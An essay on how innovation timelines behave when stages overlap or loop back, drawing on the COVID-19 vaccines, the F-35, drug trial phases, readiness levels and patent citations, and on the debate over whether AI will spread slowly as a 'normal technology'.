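Smith and Eppinger point out that a company can speed up repeated work by making each round faster, for example by testing a computer model instead of a physical prototype. It can also reduce the number of rounds by helping teams anticipate each other's results or taking unnecessary tasks out of the loop.

In the example with an expected total of eight years, halving the length of each attempt at design and testing cuts the total to 5.5 years. Halving the chance of a repeat, from 0.4 to 0.2, cuts the total only to 6.75 years. If the chance of a repeat starts at 0.8, the expected total is 18 years. Halving the length of each attempt then cuts it to 10.5 years, while halving the chance of a repeat cuts it to eight. Halving the chance of a repeat saves more time than halving the length of each attempt whenever that chance starts above two-thirds.

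Shortening each attempt can also make a repeat more likely. If a team halves the length of each attempt by designing less carefully, and this raises the chance of a repeat from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected total is still eight years. A company that reports shorter development cycles may therefore not be releasing products any sooner.

Overlap and feedback can also cancel out. Suppose the team in the eight-year example starts its first design two years before the research ends, and this doesn't affect the chance of a repeat. The expected total falls to six years, the same as three years of research followed by three years of design and testing, with no repeats. So a measured lag that equals the sum of its stages isn't evidence that the stages followed one another.

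Starting early could also make the first design more likely to fail, since its designers are guessing at results the researchers don't yet have. Later attempts could use the finished research. If the first attempt's chance of failure rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and the later ones stayed at 0.4, the expected total would be eight years, and the team would have gained nothing by starting early.

### The COVID-19 vaccines

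The first COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known recent case of overlap. These are the main dates for the one that the American company Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the virus |
| 13 January 2020 | The developers settle the genetic sequence of the vaccine |
| 16 March 2020 | Phase 1 trial: the first volunteer receives a dose |
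| 1 May 2020 | Moderna announces a deal with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza for large-scale production |
| Late May 2020 | Phase 2 trial begins, with about 600 people |
| 27 July 2020 | Phase 3 trial begins, with about 30,000 people |
| 18 December 2020 | The US regulator authorises emergency use |

Regulators normally expect results from one phase before a company starts the next. Moderna had early safety results from Phase 1 before it began Phase 3, but it didn't wait for the Phase 1 or Phase 2 trial to finish. Phase 1 was designed to follow volunteers for a year after their second dose, so it was still running when the public began to receive the vaccine. If each phase had started only after the last volunteer finished the previous one, Phase 3 could not have started until well into 2021.

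Manufacturing overlapped with the trials too. In August 2020, four months before authorisation, the US government agreed to pay about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Nearly six million were ready to distribute at authorisation. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech also made large quantities of their vaccine during the trials, and American hospitals began using it three days after it was authorised there on 11 December.

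Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney's two conditions help explain why this worked so well. Moderna finalized its vaccine's sequence two days after the genome appeared, and much of the manufacturing process would have been the same for a different sequence. A bad trial result could have made the doses worthless, but Moderna probably wouldn't have had to redesign the factory, so the risk was mostly financial. Pfizer and BioNTech handled uncertainty much as Toyota does, taking four candidates into early trials and choosing one only days before their large trial began.

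The eleven months from genome to authorisation are short partly because much of the work was already done. In 1990, researchers showed that messenger RNA injected into a mouse's muscle made it produce a protein. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter the RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Another group published a way to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus in 2017. Measured from the mouse experiment, the lag is 30 years, and much of that time went on problems that researchers had to solve before overlapping the stages could help. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s, but the difference between the two times reflects how much work remained as well as how it was organised.

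Other factors also sped up the trials. A vaccine trial can produce a result only when enough volunteers have caught the disease, and infections were rising steeply in the United States that autumn. Governments were spending heavily, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived. Nobody ran the same project with its stages in sequence for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the time saved came from overlap.

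The successful vaccines are also a selected group. The University of Queensland abandoned its candidate in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests, and Merck dropped both of its candidates the next month after weak immune responses. A forecaster estimating how long an emergency vaccine takes should count these failures too.

Still, the vaccines show that a common way of predicting the total time from past lags, adding up the usual length of each stage, can fail even with good data on every stage. For the trial phases and factory building, the sum would have been wrong by years.

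### The F-35

Overlap also led to expensive rework on the F-35 fighter aircraft. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), production started in 2006, but the Defense Department did not complete the original development programme until March 2024, more than ten years late, so the two overlapped for about 18 years. The aircraft's estimated acquisition cost rose from $233 billion in 2001 to $485 billion in December 2023. GAO had earlier identified inadequate knowledge and high levels of "concurrency", the defence term for this kind of overlap, as major drivers of the rising cost and the delays.

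One early fault shows the mechanism. In November 2010, engineers testing the durability of the short take-off version of the F-35 found cracks in a bulkhead after about 1,500 hours of simulated flying, though the airframe was supposed to last 8,000. Lockheed Martin redesigned the part, but it had already built aircraft with the old one, and these needed strengthening. If testers find such a fault before production starts, engineers change only the design and a few test aircraft. Once production is under way, they also have to retrofit every finished aircraft that has the fault. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice" in 2012.

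The pattern continued with Technology Refresh 3, an upgrade that gives the aircraft a new processor, more memory and new software. GAO reports that the processor's design was immature, so the supplier delivered too few processors, and those arrived late and with quality problems. The software was also unstable. Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late. The average delay was 238 days, up from 61 the year before. AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays* adds that the Pentagon accepted aircraft with the new hardware installed before the upgrade was complete.

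The Edge Singapore reports GAO's finding that every batch of F-35s since 2018 has included parts that did not meet specifications, which Lockheed was to correct later. In February 2026 the Defense Department told GAO that it would review options for tracking these exceptions comprehensively, but would not set up a system until it better understood the benefits. It is therefore hard to find out how much rework the parts have caused, and an outsider can't simply look up r, even though the F-35 is one of the most closely audited projects in the world.

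Whether the overlap lost time as well as money depends on the end date. The US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015, almost nine years before the original development programme ended. The early start may well have saved time in reaching a first usable squadron. If the end date is instead when the aircraft was finished and fully tested, rework probably used up much of the saving and may have made the total time longer. To settle this, we would need to know how long development would have taken if Lockheed had built only test aircraft until the design was stable.

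Overlap can't safely be blamed for all of the F-35's problems. Some of the cost growth comes from new capabilities the Pentagon added during the programme. In 2025 only 38.6% of the Air Force's F-35s could fly at least one type of mission, according to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025 amid software issues*. But shortages of spare parts contributed to this, and they could have happened even with a perfect design.

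GAO says that leading companies repeat cycles of design, validation and production, and it does not conclude that design must be complete before production begins, either. It wants the F-35 programme to make more use of digital models that developers can test in simulation. This is also feedback, but changing a digital model costs far less than taking apart an aircraft.

The vaccine makers and the F-35 programme both began production before testing had finished. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the makers would have thrown doses away. When the F-35 failed a test, engineers had to redesign the faulty part and then fix every aircraft that had it. A forecaster who sees two stages overlapping needs to know whether a failed test is more likely to mean discarding output or redoing earlier work.

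### Medical research as parallel tracks

Most histories of technology list one date after another, which hides overlap and feedback. Hanney and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to measure lags in medical research. They began with the process marker model, in which a researcher dates a series of milestones, such as the first study in humans and regulatory approval, and measures the time between them. Each milestone is a definite event, so different researchers should get the same answer.

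The method tends to assume a single key study at each step. This is reasonable for a drug, but a psychological therapy may rest on a group of related studies spread over many years. The model's developers recognised that feedback happens, but their diagram still suggested a steady progression from research to treatment.

Hanney and colleagues replaced the single line with a matrix of parallel tracks. The tracks fall into four groups, which cover discovery research, research on humans together with reviews of the evidence, public policy, and clinical practice. Each track can start before the previous one ends. A treatment that stalls can also move back to an earlier track until somebody solves the problem.

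The researchers still needed dates to measure anything. They collected nearly 200 possible milestones and eventually cut them to 11, including the start of a key study, its main publication, regulatory approval and the first routine use in British patients. They wanted milestones with clear dates in generally available records. They increasingly saw the start of each track as especially important. The same milestone can occur in several tracks, or more than once in the same track.

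The matrix separates how long work on one track lasts from how long it takes for work on the next to begin. If a laboratory study runs for six years and the first trial in patients starts after four, a researcher can record both figures, and the two-year difference is the overlap.

They tried the matrix on seven treatments for heart disease and mental illness. These cases show that researchers can use it to record medical innovation, and that overlap is common enough to be worth recording. The cases can't show how much time the overlap saved, because nobody knows when the treatments would have arrived if each track had waited for the one before it. They also can't show how often early work is wasted, because all seven led to treatments.

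Hanney and colleagues consider some of a lag useful, because doctors need to know that a treatment is safe and that it works, and finding out takes time. They also suggest that giving one treatment priority may lengthen the wait for another. If a hospital moves its research nurses from a cancer trial to a vaccine trial, the vaccine's lag gets shorter and the cancer drug's gets longer, but a study of the vaccine alone will miss the cancer drug's delay.

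## Where stages do follow one another

Hanney and colleagues describe a need for evidence, and regulators make it a rule. A company can overlap its trials and build its factory early, but it can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. Since some stages do follow one another, a forecaster may be wrong to stop adding up stages entirely.

### What defenders of the linear model defend

Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (*In Defense of the Linear Model*, 2010) accept that some criticisms of the model are well grounded. But they distinguish a full description of the model from the caricature that critics usually attack, and argue that a refined version can accommodate many of the objections. In a 2008 draft of the paper, they asked why a concept that everybody calls discredited still attracts so much hostility.

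They also argue that the linear model doesn't imply any particular policy. Getting from "technology draws on basic research" to "the government should pay for basic research" takes a further assumption, such as that companies won't pay for results their competitors can use. Someone who thinks companies will pay can accept the same model and reach the opposite conclusion, so disliking Bush's policy is no reason to reject the sequence.

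Oliveira (2014), in *Technology and basic science*, agrees with Edgerton that nobody ever believed innovation followed a neat sequence of steps, but thinks that attacks on this idea distract from Bush's actual claim about basic research. He also reports a partial defence of the linear model from 1996 by Christopher Freeman, the British economist who founded innovation studies. Freeman considered what sorts of innovation environmental problems would require and concluded that elements of the "much derided linear model" might be needed after all.

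These defences support the claim that technology depends on science more than the claim that innovation has stages with definite lengths. A defender can accept, for example, that customers' complaints lead to redesign and still maintain that most of the influence runs from research towards use. But a forecaster who accepts this can no longer add up the stages to get the total time, because no list of stages includes the time taken when work returns to an earlier stage. The refined model may well describe innovation better but be less useful for predicting how long it takes.

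In some convincing historical cases, the science had to come first. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020) acknowledges several of them, although it argues against the linear model. The electric generator depends on Michael Faraday's discovery in 1831 that a moving magnet creates a current in a nearby wire. Leo Baekeland made the first synthetic plastic by experimenting with compounds that earlier researchers had shown to be promising. Sanitary reformers who judged water by its look, smell and taste made limited progress against disease, and cities began to kill microbes in water with chlorine only after germ theory had linked microbes to disease.

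In such cases the science had to start first, but it didn't have to be finished. Bell Labs would not have set up a semiconductor group before physicists had identified semiconductors as a material. The group's researchers then revised the theory several times while building the transistor, and each revision helped them make the next device. Writers quoted on the blog Nintil add that scientific principles are "rarely enough" even in medicine and semiconductors, the fields where science most clearly seems to come first.

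Medicine also has treatments that worked before anyone could explain them. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody explained its mechanism until 1971. The smallpox vaccine of 1796 did not depend on germ theory, but almost ninety years passed before anyone repeated its success with another disease. A forecaster in 1790 who expected vaccines to require a theory of infection would have been roughly right about all of them except smallpox.

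### What can enforce an order

Logic, physical processes and rules can all stop people from starting a stage early. They differ in how firmly they fix the order and in what it takes to shorten the wait.

Nobody can test a device that doesn't exist, and no amount of money changes that. But this constraint covers very little, because testing can begin as soon as one prototype exists, even if the designers are already working on the next version. There is also no logical minimum to how long the first prototype takes to make, and money and better tools can shorten that time a great deal. Engineers can even test a simulation before they build anything, though they will learn only later whether it was accurate.

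Physical dependence usually fixes the order of stages just as strictly, and it often sets a minimum time as well. A chip factory has to be built before it can produce anything, and an advanced chip then takes around three months to pass through it. Money can pay for a second construction crew or a plant that already exists, but it does much less to shorten a process that runs at its own speed. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however many patients it enrolls.

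People usually shorten such waits by settling for indirect evidence. Drug makers store a medicine in hot, humid conditions for six months and use the results to help justify a longer shelf life than they have had time to observe. They also keep samples at normal temperatures to check the prediction.

A gate is a rule, so its strength depends on who made it and who can waive it. Managers can waive their own gates at will, including the safety tests that AI companies set themselves before a release. Legal gates are harder to relax, though governments do relax them in emergencies. Money can shorten the wait at a gate without removing the gate. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that allow the US regulator to employ more reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs roughly halved between 1993 and 2001, though other changes in those years may have helped.

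A boundary between two stages can exist for several of these reasons at once. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until engineers have designed it, a factory has built one and a regulator has certified it. If a country abolished certification, its airlines would still have to wait for the factory to build the aircraft.

### Drug development, gate by gate

Drug development is the strongest case for stages, because each one has its own purpose and a recorded start. Before anyone takes a new drug, the company tests it in cells and animals. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) allows about a year for this preclinical work, after about four and a half years spent finding a compound worth testing. In the United States, the company then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its results, its trial plan and details of how it makes the drug. The trial may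 begin 30 days later if the FDA doesn't object and an ethics board has approved it.

The table below combines the FDA's guide to the phases with averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors*, which the trade association BIO and its partners published in 2021.

| Step | Main question | People in a typical trial | How long the FDA says it takes | Average time in the step | Share that advance |
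|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is the drug safe enough, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are its side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it help enough to outweigh its harms? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | Does the evidence justify selling it? | None | About 8 months if urgent, otherwise about 12 | 1.3 years | 91% |

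The averages add up to 10.5 years, and about 8% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market.

The two columns of times differ because the FDA gives the length of a trial, while BIO gives the time a drug spends in a phase, which presumably also includes second trials, analysis, meetings with regulators and the search for money. A Phase 1 trial lasts several months, but drugs spend 2.3 years in Phase 1. So even if every drug must go through Phase 1 before Phase 2, the trial itself doesn't explain most of the wait.

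American drug rules are strict at only two points, the first human dose and the first sale. Since 1962, the law has required companies to show substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug works before they sell it. Under the FDA's regulations, the phases between those two points are generally sequential but may overlap. The FDA can halt a trial it considers unsafe, but no general rule prohibits a company from starting Phase 3 while Phase 2 is still running.

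Companies mostly wait for Phase 2 results anyway before starting Phase 3, and with good reason, because only 29% of drugs get through Phase 2. If companies ran both phases at once, they would start about three and a half Phase 3 trials for each drug that passed Phase 2. Governments accepted this kind of cost for the COVID-19 vaccines. For an ordinary drug, a company would be risking its own money, and many more patients would receive something useless or harmful.

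Cancer researchers have gone further and merged the phases. In 2011 the American company Merck began what was meant to be a small Phase 1 trial of pembrolizumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. When tumours shrank, Merck kept adding groups of patients to the same trial, which eventually included more than 1,200 people. The FDA approved the drug for advanced melanoma in September 2014, about three and a half years after the trial began, based on evidence from one group of 173 patients. This accelerated approval relied on the shrinking of tumours, and Merck had to confirm afterwards that patients benefited.

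A company that merges trial phases still has to answer the questions each phase was meant to answer. Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib went from its first human dose in 2018 to accelerated approval in May 2021, after a combined Phase 1 and Phase 2 trial. The FDA then required Amgen to find out whether a quarter of the approved dose would work as well. Companies traditionally settle the dose before Phase 3, but Amgen did some of that work after the launch.

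The boundary between two trial phases is therefore partly a choice about when to learn something. Approval was a real boundary for both drugs, since neither company could sell its drug without it, but the FDA had some choice about how much evidence to require. Both drugs succeeded, and people were willing to hurry them because their early results were striking. The time saved would probably have been smaller for an average drug.

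### Readiness levels are not dates

NASA grades new technology on a scale that looks like a finely divided linear model. Its engineers began developing the scale in the 1970s, and it now has nine "technology readiness levels". At level 1, somebody has observed the basic principles. At level 3, experiments show that the concept can work. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions like those it will face, and at level 9, the finished system has worked on a real mission. Other agencies and many companies have adopted the scale.

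Some of this order is logically necessary, because a system can't complete a mission before it exists. But the levels only rank technologies by maturity. Level 6 is not two-thirds of the way to level 9 in years, cost or difficulty, and the definitions don't specify the time between levels.

The James Webb Space Telescope needed ten new technologies. Nine passed an independent review of their maturity in January 2007, and the last, a cooler for one of the instruments, met its target that April. The telescope launched in December 2021, nearly 15 years after the review. Engineers spent those years building, assembling and testing the observatory, and the maturity of the ten technologies was a poor guide to how long that would take.

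A technology can also move down the scale. Under NASA's guidance, a proven component drops to level 5 when engineers put it into a new design for a new environment, and it stays there until they have tested it again. A battery that has worked for years in orbit may be quite immature for use on the surface of Venus, so a technology's level means little unless the intended use is also stated.

The scale's levels have to follow in order only when an organisation uses them to decide whether a project can proceed. NASA expects a project's new technologies to have reached level 6 by the review that concludes its preliminary design, and that review has a date. Even then, someone has to judge correctly whether a technology is ready, and the Defense Department got this wrong with the Lance missile.

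### Whether patents show that research came first

The best large-scale evidence that inventions depend on earlier research comes from citations. A patent has to cite "prior art", the earlier work it builds on, which is usually another patent but can be a scientific paper (Kellogg Insight). In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones joined 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers into a single citation network and looked for the shortest chain from each patent back to a paper. A patent that cites a paper is one link away from science, and one that cites no papers but cites a patent that does is two links away.

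They found that 61% of patents had a citation chain back to at least one paper, and that 80% of papers with at least one citation had a chain forward to a later patent. Most of the connected patents and papers were two to four links from the other group. Jones said he had not expected such widespread interaction between science and invention.

Each citation leads to something older, so more links also mean more years. If every citation reached back seven years, a patent three links from a paper would rest on science about 21 years old. That would be the age of the knowledge, not the time anyone took to develop it, and the inventor might have needed six months.

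Connections between patents and papers are easy to find when citation chains can be any length. If only 10% of patents cited a paper directly, and each patent cited five earlier patents at random, about 47% of patents would be within two links of a paper and 96% within three. Ahmadpoor and Jones found no chain for 39% of patents, perhaps because inventors cite mostly within their own field rather than at random. A good deal of invention therefore seems to have no traceable connection to published research.

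A connection between a patent and an earlier paper shows that the knowledge existed before the patent, but not that research started the innovation. An engineer with a faulty prototype might search the literature and find a useful paper from 1985. The resulting patent would cite that paper, just as it would if the engineer had read the paper first and then thought of a product. Kline and Rosenberg's model and the linear model both predict the citation. The method also can't detect inventions that led to new science, such as the steam engine, because it follows patents back to earlier papers. And patent citations are meant to mark out what the inventor can legally claim, so they are an incomplete record of what the inventor learned from.

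Han and Magee (2017), in *Testing the science/technology relationship by analysis of patent citations of scientific papers*, examined 605,212 patents in 44 fields of technology, which cited a total of 395,338 papers. They knew of only one clean case in which new science led more or less directly to new technology, the spin-valve sensor, which reads data from magnetic disks and relies on a discovery that later won a Nobel Prize. They add that there may be a handful of others. Nobody could investigate the origins of 600,000 patents one by one, so this covers only the cases they knew of, but it suggests that such cases are unusual.

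They also found that in 2010 the average field of technology cited papers from 36 of 176 scientific categories. This makes it hard to date the end of a "research stage", because research in 36 subjects doesn't end at the same time, or at all. Their comparison of newly emerging groups of patents with newly emerging scientific topics fits the linear model better, because the patents could come first but usually didn't.

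### A test for each boundary

For each boundary between stages, a forecaster can ask what would happen if someone tried to start the next stage today. If there would be nothing to test, the plant wouldn't exist yet or a regulator would stop them, the next stage has to wait. If people could start but usually prefer to wait, the stages can overlap, and the forecaster should expect them to when somebody is in enough of a hurry. If nobody can say what would happen, the two stages probably aren't distinct in practice, and it is safer to merge them and use their combined length.

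Even a real boundary between stages in the past helps forecast a new technology's timeline only if it also applies to that technology. Aspirin went on sale 63 years before American law required proof that a drug works, so its history doesn't show how long approval takes now. The same problem arises if the new technology falls under a different regulator, or under none.

When a boundary passes, the forecaster still needs to separate the wait it enforces from the time people have usually taken. Suppose a company has finished preclinical testing of a drug for an urgent disease and must wait 30 days before giving the first dose. Assume that the regulator wants results from patients followed for a year, and then takes its usual eight months to review them. Those waits total 21 months, plus the time to recruit patients. Unless the rules or the required evidence change, the company can't get approval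 sooner, however much it spends. The average time from Phase 1 to approval is 10.5 years, six times those 21 months. Most of the difference comes from repeated trials, shortages of money and caution about paying for Phase 3 too early, all of which a company or a government could change without breaking any rule.

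## The argument that AI's effects must pass through slow stages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades. They argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies with uses almost everywhere did. Some of the delays they describe are required by rules, like the 30-day wait before a new drug's first human dose. Most are just the time people needed in the past, and critics doubt that people will need as long with AI.

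### Four stages and their measures

The essay uses the sequence of invention (here, a new AI method), innovation and diffusion. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start using a product, and adaptation, when organisations, laws and social norms change to suit it. He gives each stage a measure and some "speed limits".

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
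|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do | Herding, when researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies, which test whether professionals work better with the product | Unreliable models, and the remaining work of turning a model into a product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | The time people take to learn, and worries about safety |
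| Adaptation | Extremely personalised software | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

People often use a measure of one stage as evidence about another. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, and many took this as evidence about the future of lawyers. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. It doesn't test whether a model can prepare a legal filing for a particular client, which is harder to score because there is no answer key. Narayanan and Kapoor think the easiest tasks to score are usually the least like professional work.

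In the 1950s, Maclaurin also proposed statistics for each step of his sequence. Most of them don't show how long a step takes, and neither do AI measures such as benchmarks. A benchmark can show that this year's model is better than last year's, but not how long a company will take to build something useful with it.

The four stages are also kinds of activity that all go on at once, rather than periods whose lengths could be added up, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to calculate a total.

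### Chess and driving

Their model isn't simply linear either, because later stages supply the experience that earlier ones need, much as customers' complaints inform the next design in the chain-linked model. Narayanan writes in his slides that "Learning from the internet is over", meaning that AI must now learn by doing. If so, each round of progress has to wait until people have used the results of the previous one.

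Their main illustration contrasts two learning loops. AlphaZero, a program Google DeepMind announced in 2017, started with little more than the rules of chess and became better than any human within hours by playing against itself. It played about 44 million games in nine hours of training, which would have taken 5,000 years if played one after another at an hour each.

Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produces better data, and engineers use the data to improve the software. But the process took more than two decades because mistakes in traffic, unlike mistakes in chess, can kill people. Safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

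Suppose a car needs a billion miles of experience, and its maker starts with 1,000 miles and can safely double the total each year. Reaching a billion would take about 20 years, because 1,000 doubled 20 times is about a billion. If the maker could safely multiply the total by ten each year, it would take six years. If a simulation were accurate enough to replace road driving, it might take days.

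Driverless services have grown since the essay appeared. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, first opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020 and started carrying the public on freeways in November 2025. In February 2026 the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about twice as many as a year earlier.

This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how the technology developed, which took eleven years to reach a first public service and another five to reach freeways. But it also shows that a slow loop can speed up. Someone who took the first two decades as the normal pace would have expected slower growth than last year's. Still, six metropolitan areas are a small part of one country, and 400,000 rides are a tiny fraction of the car journeys Americans make in a week.

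### The argument in steps

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview, not defending a proposition, so the following is a reconstruction:

1. AI has its effects, good and bad, when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. People, firms and institutions adapt slowly, even to technology that is already available.
3. In tasks where mistakes are costly, AI can improve further only with experience from real use.
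4. So AI will take decades to transform the economy.

The claims about deployment and adaptation, if true, are enough to show that AI's effects will be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. If the claim about experience is also true, AI itself will improve slowly in the tasks that matter most.

The stages themselves do not give a number of years. The forecast of "decades" is based on the total time that earlier technologies took, since electricity, computers and the internet each needed several decades to have their full effect. Using total lags is safer than adding up estimates for each stage, but it assumes that AI resembles those technologies in the ways that determined how long they took, which the critics dispute.

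### Whether the whole economy has to adopt AI

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses human abilities within a few years. It replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group accepts that somebody has to use AI for it to have effects, but doesn't think those users have to be hospitals and factories. In its scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI laboratories, followed by governments and the military.

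AI laboratories have far fewer reasons than the cautious hospital to delay using AI. Their staff understand AI better than anyone, few regulations stop them from using a new model on the day it is ready, and they have an obvious use for it in their own research. The AI Futures Project expects that use to lead to AI capable enough to remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that is right, years of slow adoption in the rest of the economy would not delay the important events.

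The evidence about governments and the military is thinner. The reply cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the Defense Department and four AI companies. The survey doesn't show what the employees used AI for, and signing a contract is an early step in adoption.

In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan limit their own claim about deployment. They say their argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The harm from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

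This concession is larger than it may appear. Schools, hospitals and power grids, which they list among the systems most at risk, do have to go through organisational adoption before AI can help defend them. If attackers can use a new capability within days and a hospital needs three years to adopt it for defence, slow diffusion makes the danger worse. A forecaster can therefore accept their view that office jobs will change slowly and still expect serious harm soon.

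### Who sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence for slow adoption comes from decisions with serious consequences. They collected about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old methods, and almost none used modern AI.

They see good reasons for this caution. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

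The AI Futures Project says that these examples cover only the most conservative users, while the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads. Doctors could open ChatGPT on their phones without waiting for a hospital to approve it. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group also points to the social network X, whose chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in July 2025 after an untested update. The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

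Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), citing an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the other survey's 76%, and the two surveys probably differ in whom they asked and what they counted. Neither shows how often a chatbot changed a treatment.

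In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four driverless-car companies and find that the safer ones did better, which is some evidence against the view that the boldest companies set the pace. Waymo, the most cautious, leads the industry. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture. One of its cars killed a pedestrian in a 2018 test, and Uber later sold the unit. Cruise expanded aggressively and lost its licence, after which its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis. But four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which has also been aggressive, is still competing.

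Yet Uber had built its main business by ignoring taxi laws, as Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, points out in *Lab vs. Life* (2025). It was just as bold with driverless cars. Passengers liked the taxi service enough to put up with the lawbreaking, and a failure usually affected only one ride. But a fault in driverless software can be in every car, and a company can lose its permission to operate after one death.

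So it seems to matter who suffers from mistakes and how soon. Bold users will probably determine how fast AI is adopted for writing code or drafting letters, where someone can easily check the work. In surgery or aviation, a bold user who fails may delay adoption by everyone else.

### Why adoption figures disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics often look at the same figures and draw opposite conclusions. One reason is that "adoption" can mean three things. Reach is how many people or firms use a technology at all, and intensity is how much of their work they use it for. Reorganisation is the change in how they work, which affects how much they gain from each hour of use. As a rough formula:

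gain in productivity = share of work hours in which people use AI × gain during those hours

The formula leaves out the number of users because many users can add up to very few hours. One study found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. It estimated that this raised productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures are exactly a quarter of the shares of hours, so the calculation assumes that people get 25% more done while using AI, and nobody had measured the gain across the economy.

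The AI Futures Project objects that the time people spend using something is a poor guide to its importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it has transformed shopping. One conversation with a chatbot could also change a national policy, as may have happened with American tariffs in April 2025, though the government denies it. This is a good objection to using hours alone. In the formula, it means that the gain in some hours could be far more than 25%.

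Reorganisation is the slowest part. The economic historian Paul David found that the gains from electricity barely appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Even wide use of electric motors brought American factories little gain until their owners redesigned buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

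More recent figures show the same division. OpenAI publishes the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported the results in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* in August 2026. The consulting firm McKinsey asks companies about profits and about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), most recently in *The state of AI in 2026*, also published in August.

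| Measure | Figure | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT, February 2026 | About 900 million | Reach among individuals |
| US firms that use AI, 2026 | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier | Reach among firms |
| US work hours with generative AI, August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% | Intensity |
| Companies with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up agents, 2026 | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier | Reach, and the start of reorganisation |
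| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit, 2026 | 37%, unchanged | Results |

ChatGPT's growth counts against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. In September 2025 they dismissed a popular chart of its first 100 million users, noting that it took about another year to reach 200 million. They took this as a sign that growth had slowed once curious people had tried it. The number of users has since more than quadrupled, so the slowdown did not last. They would presumably reply that this figure still shows only how many people use ChatGPT.

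Extrapolating from the Census figure gives a timeline between those of the two camps. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, half of American firms will use it in a little under five years. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, with growth speeding up towards the middle, it will take about three and a half years. Both estimates are crude because they extrapolate from one small change. They also count a firm that uses AI for one minor task the same as one that has rebuilt itself around AI, and a small shop the same as a company with 100,000 employees.

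McKinsey's results are what one would expect if large companies had begun to reorganise but had not yet benefited much, or if the technology weren't very useful. Profit is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Electricity would have produced similarly flat results for decades.

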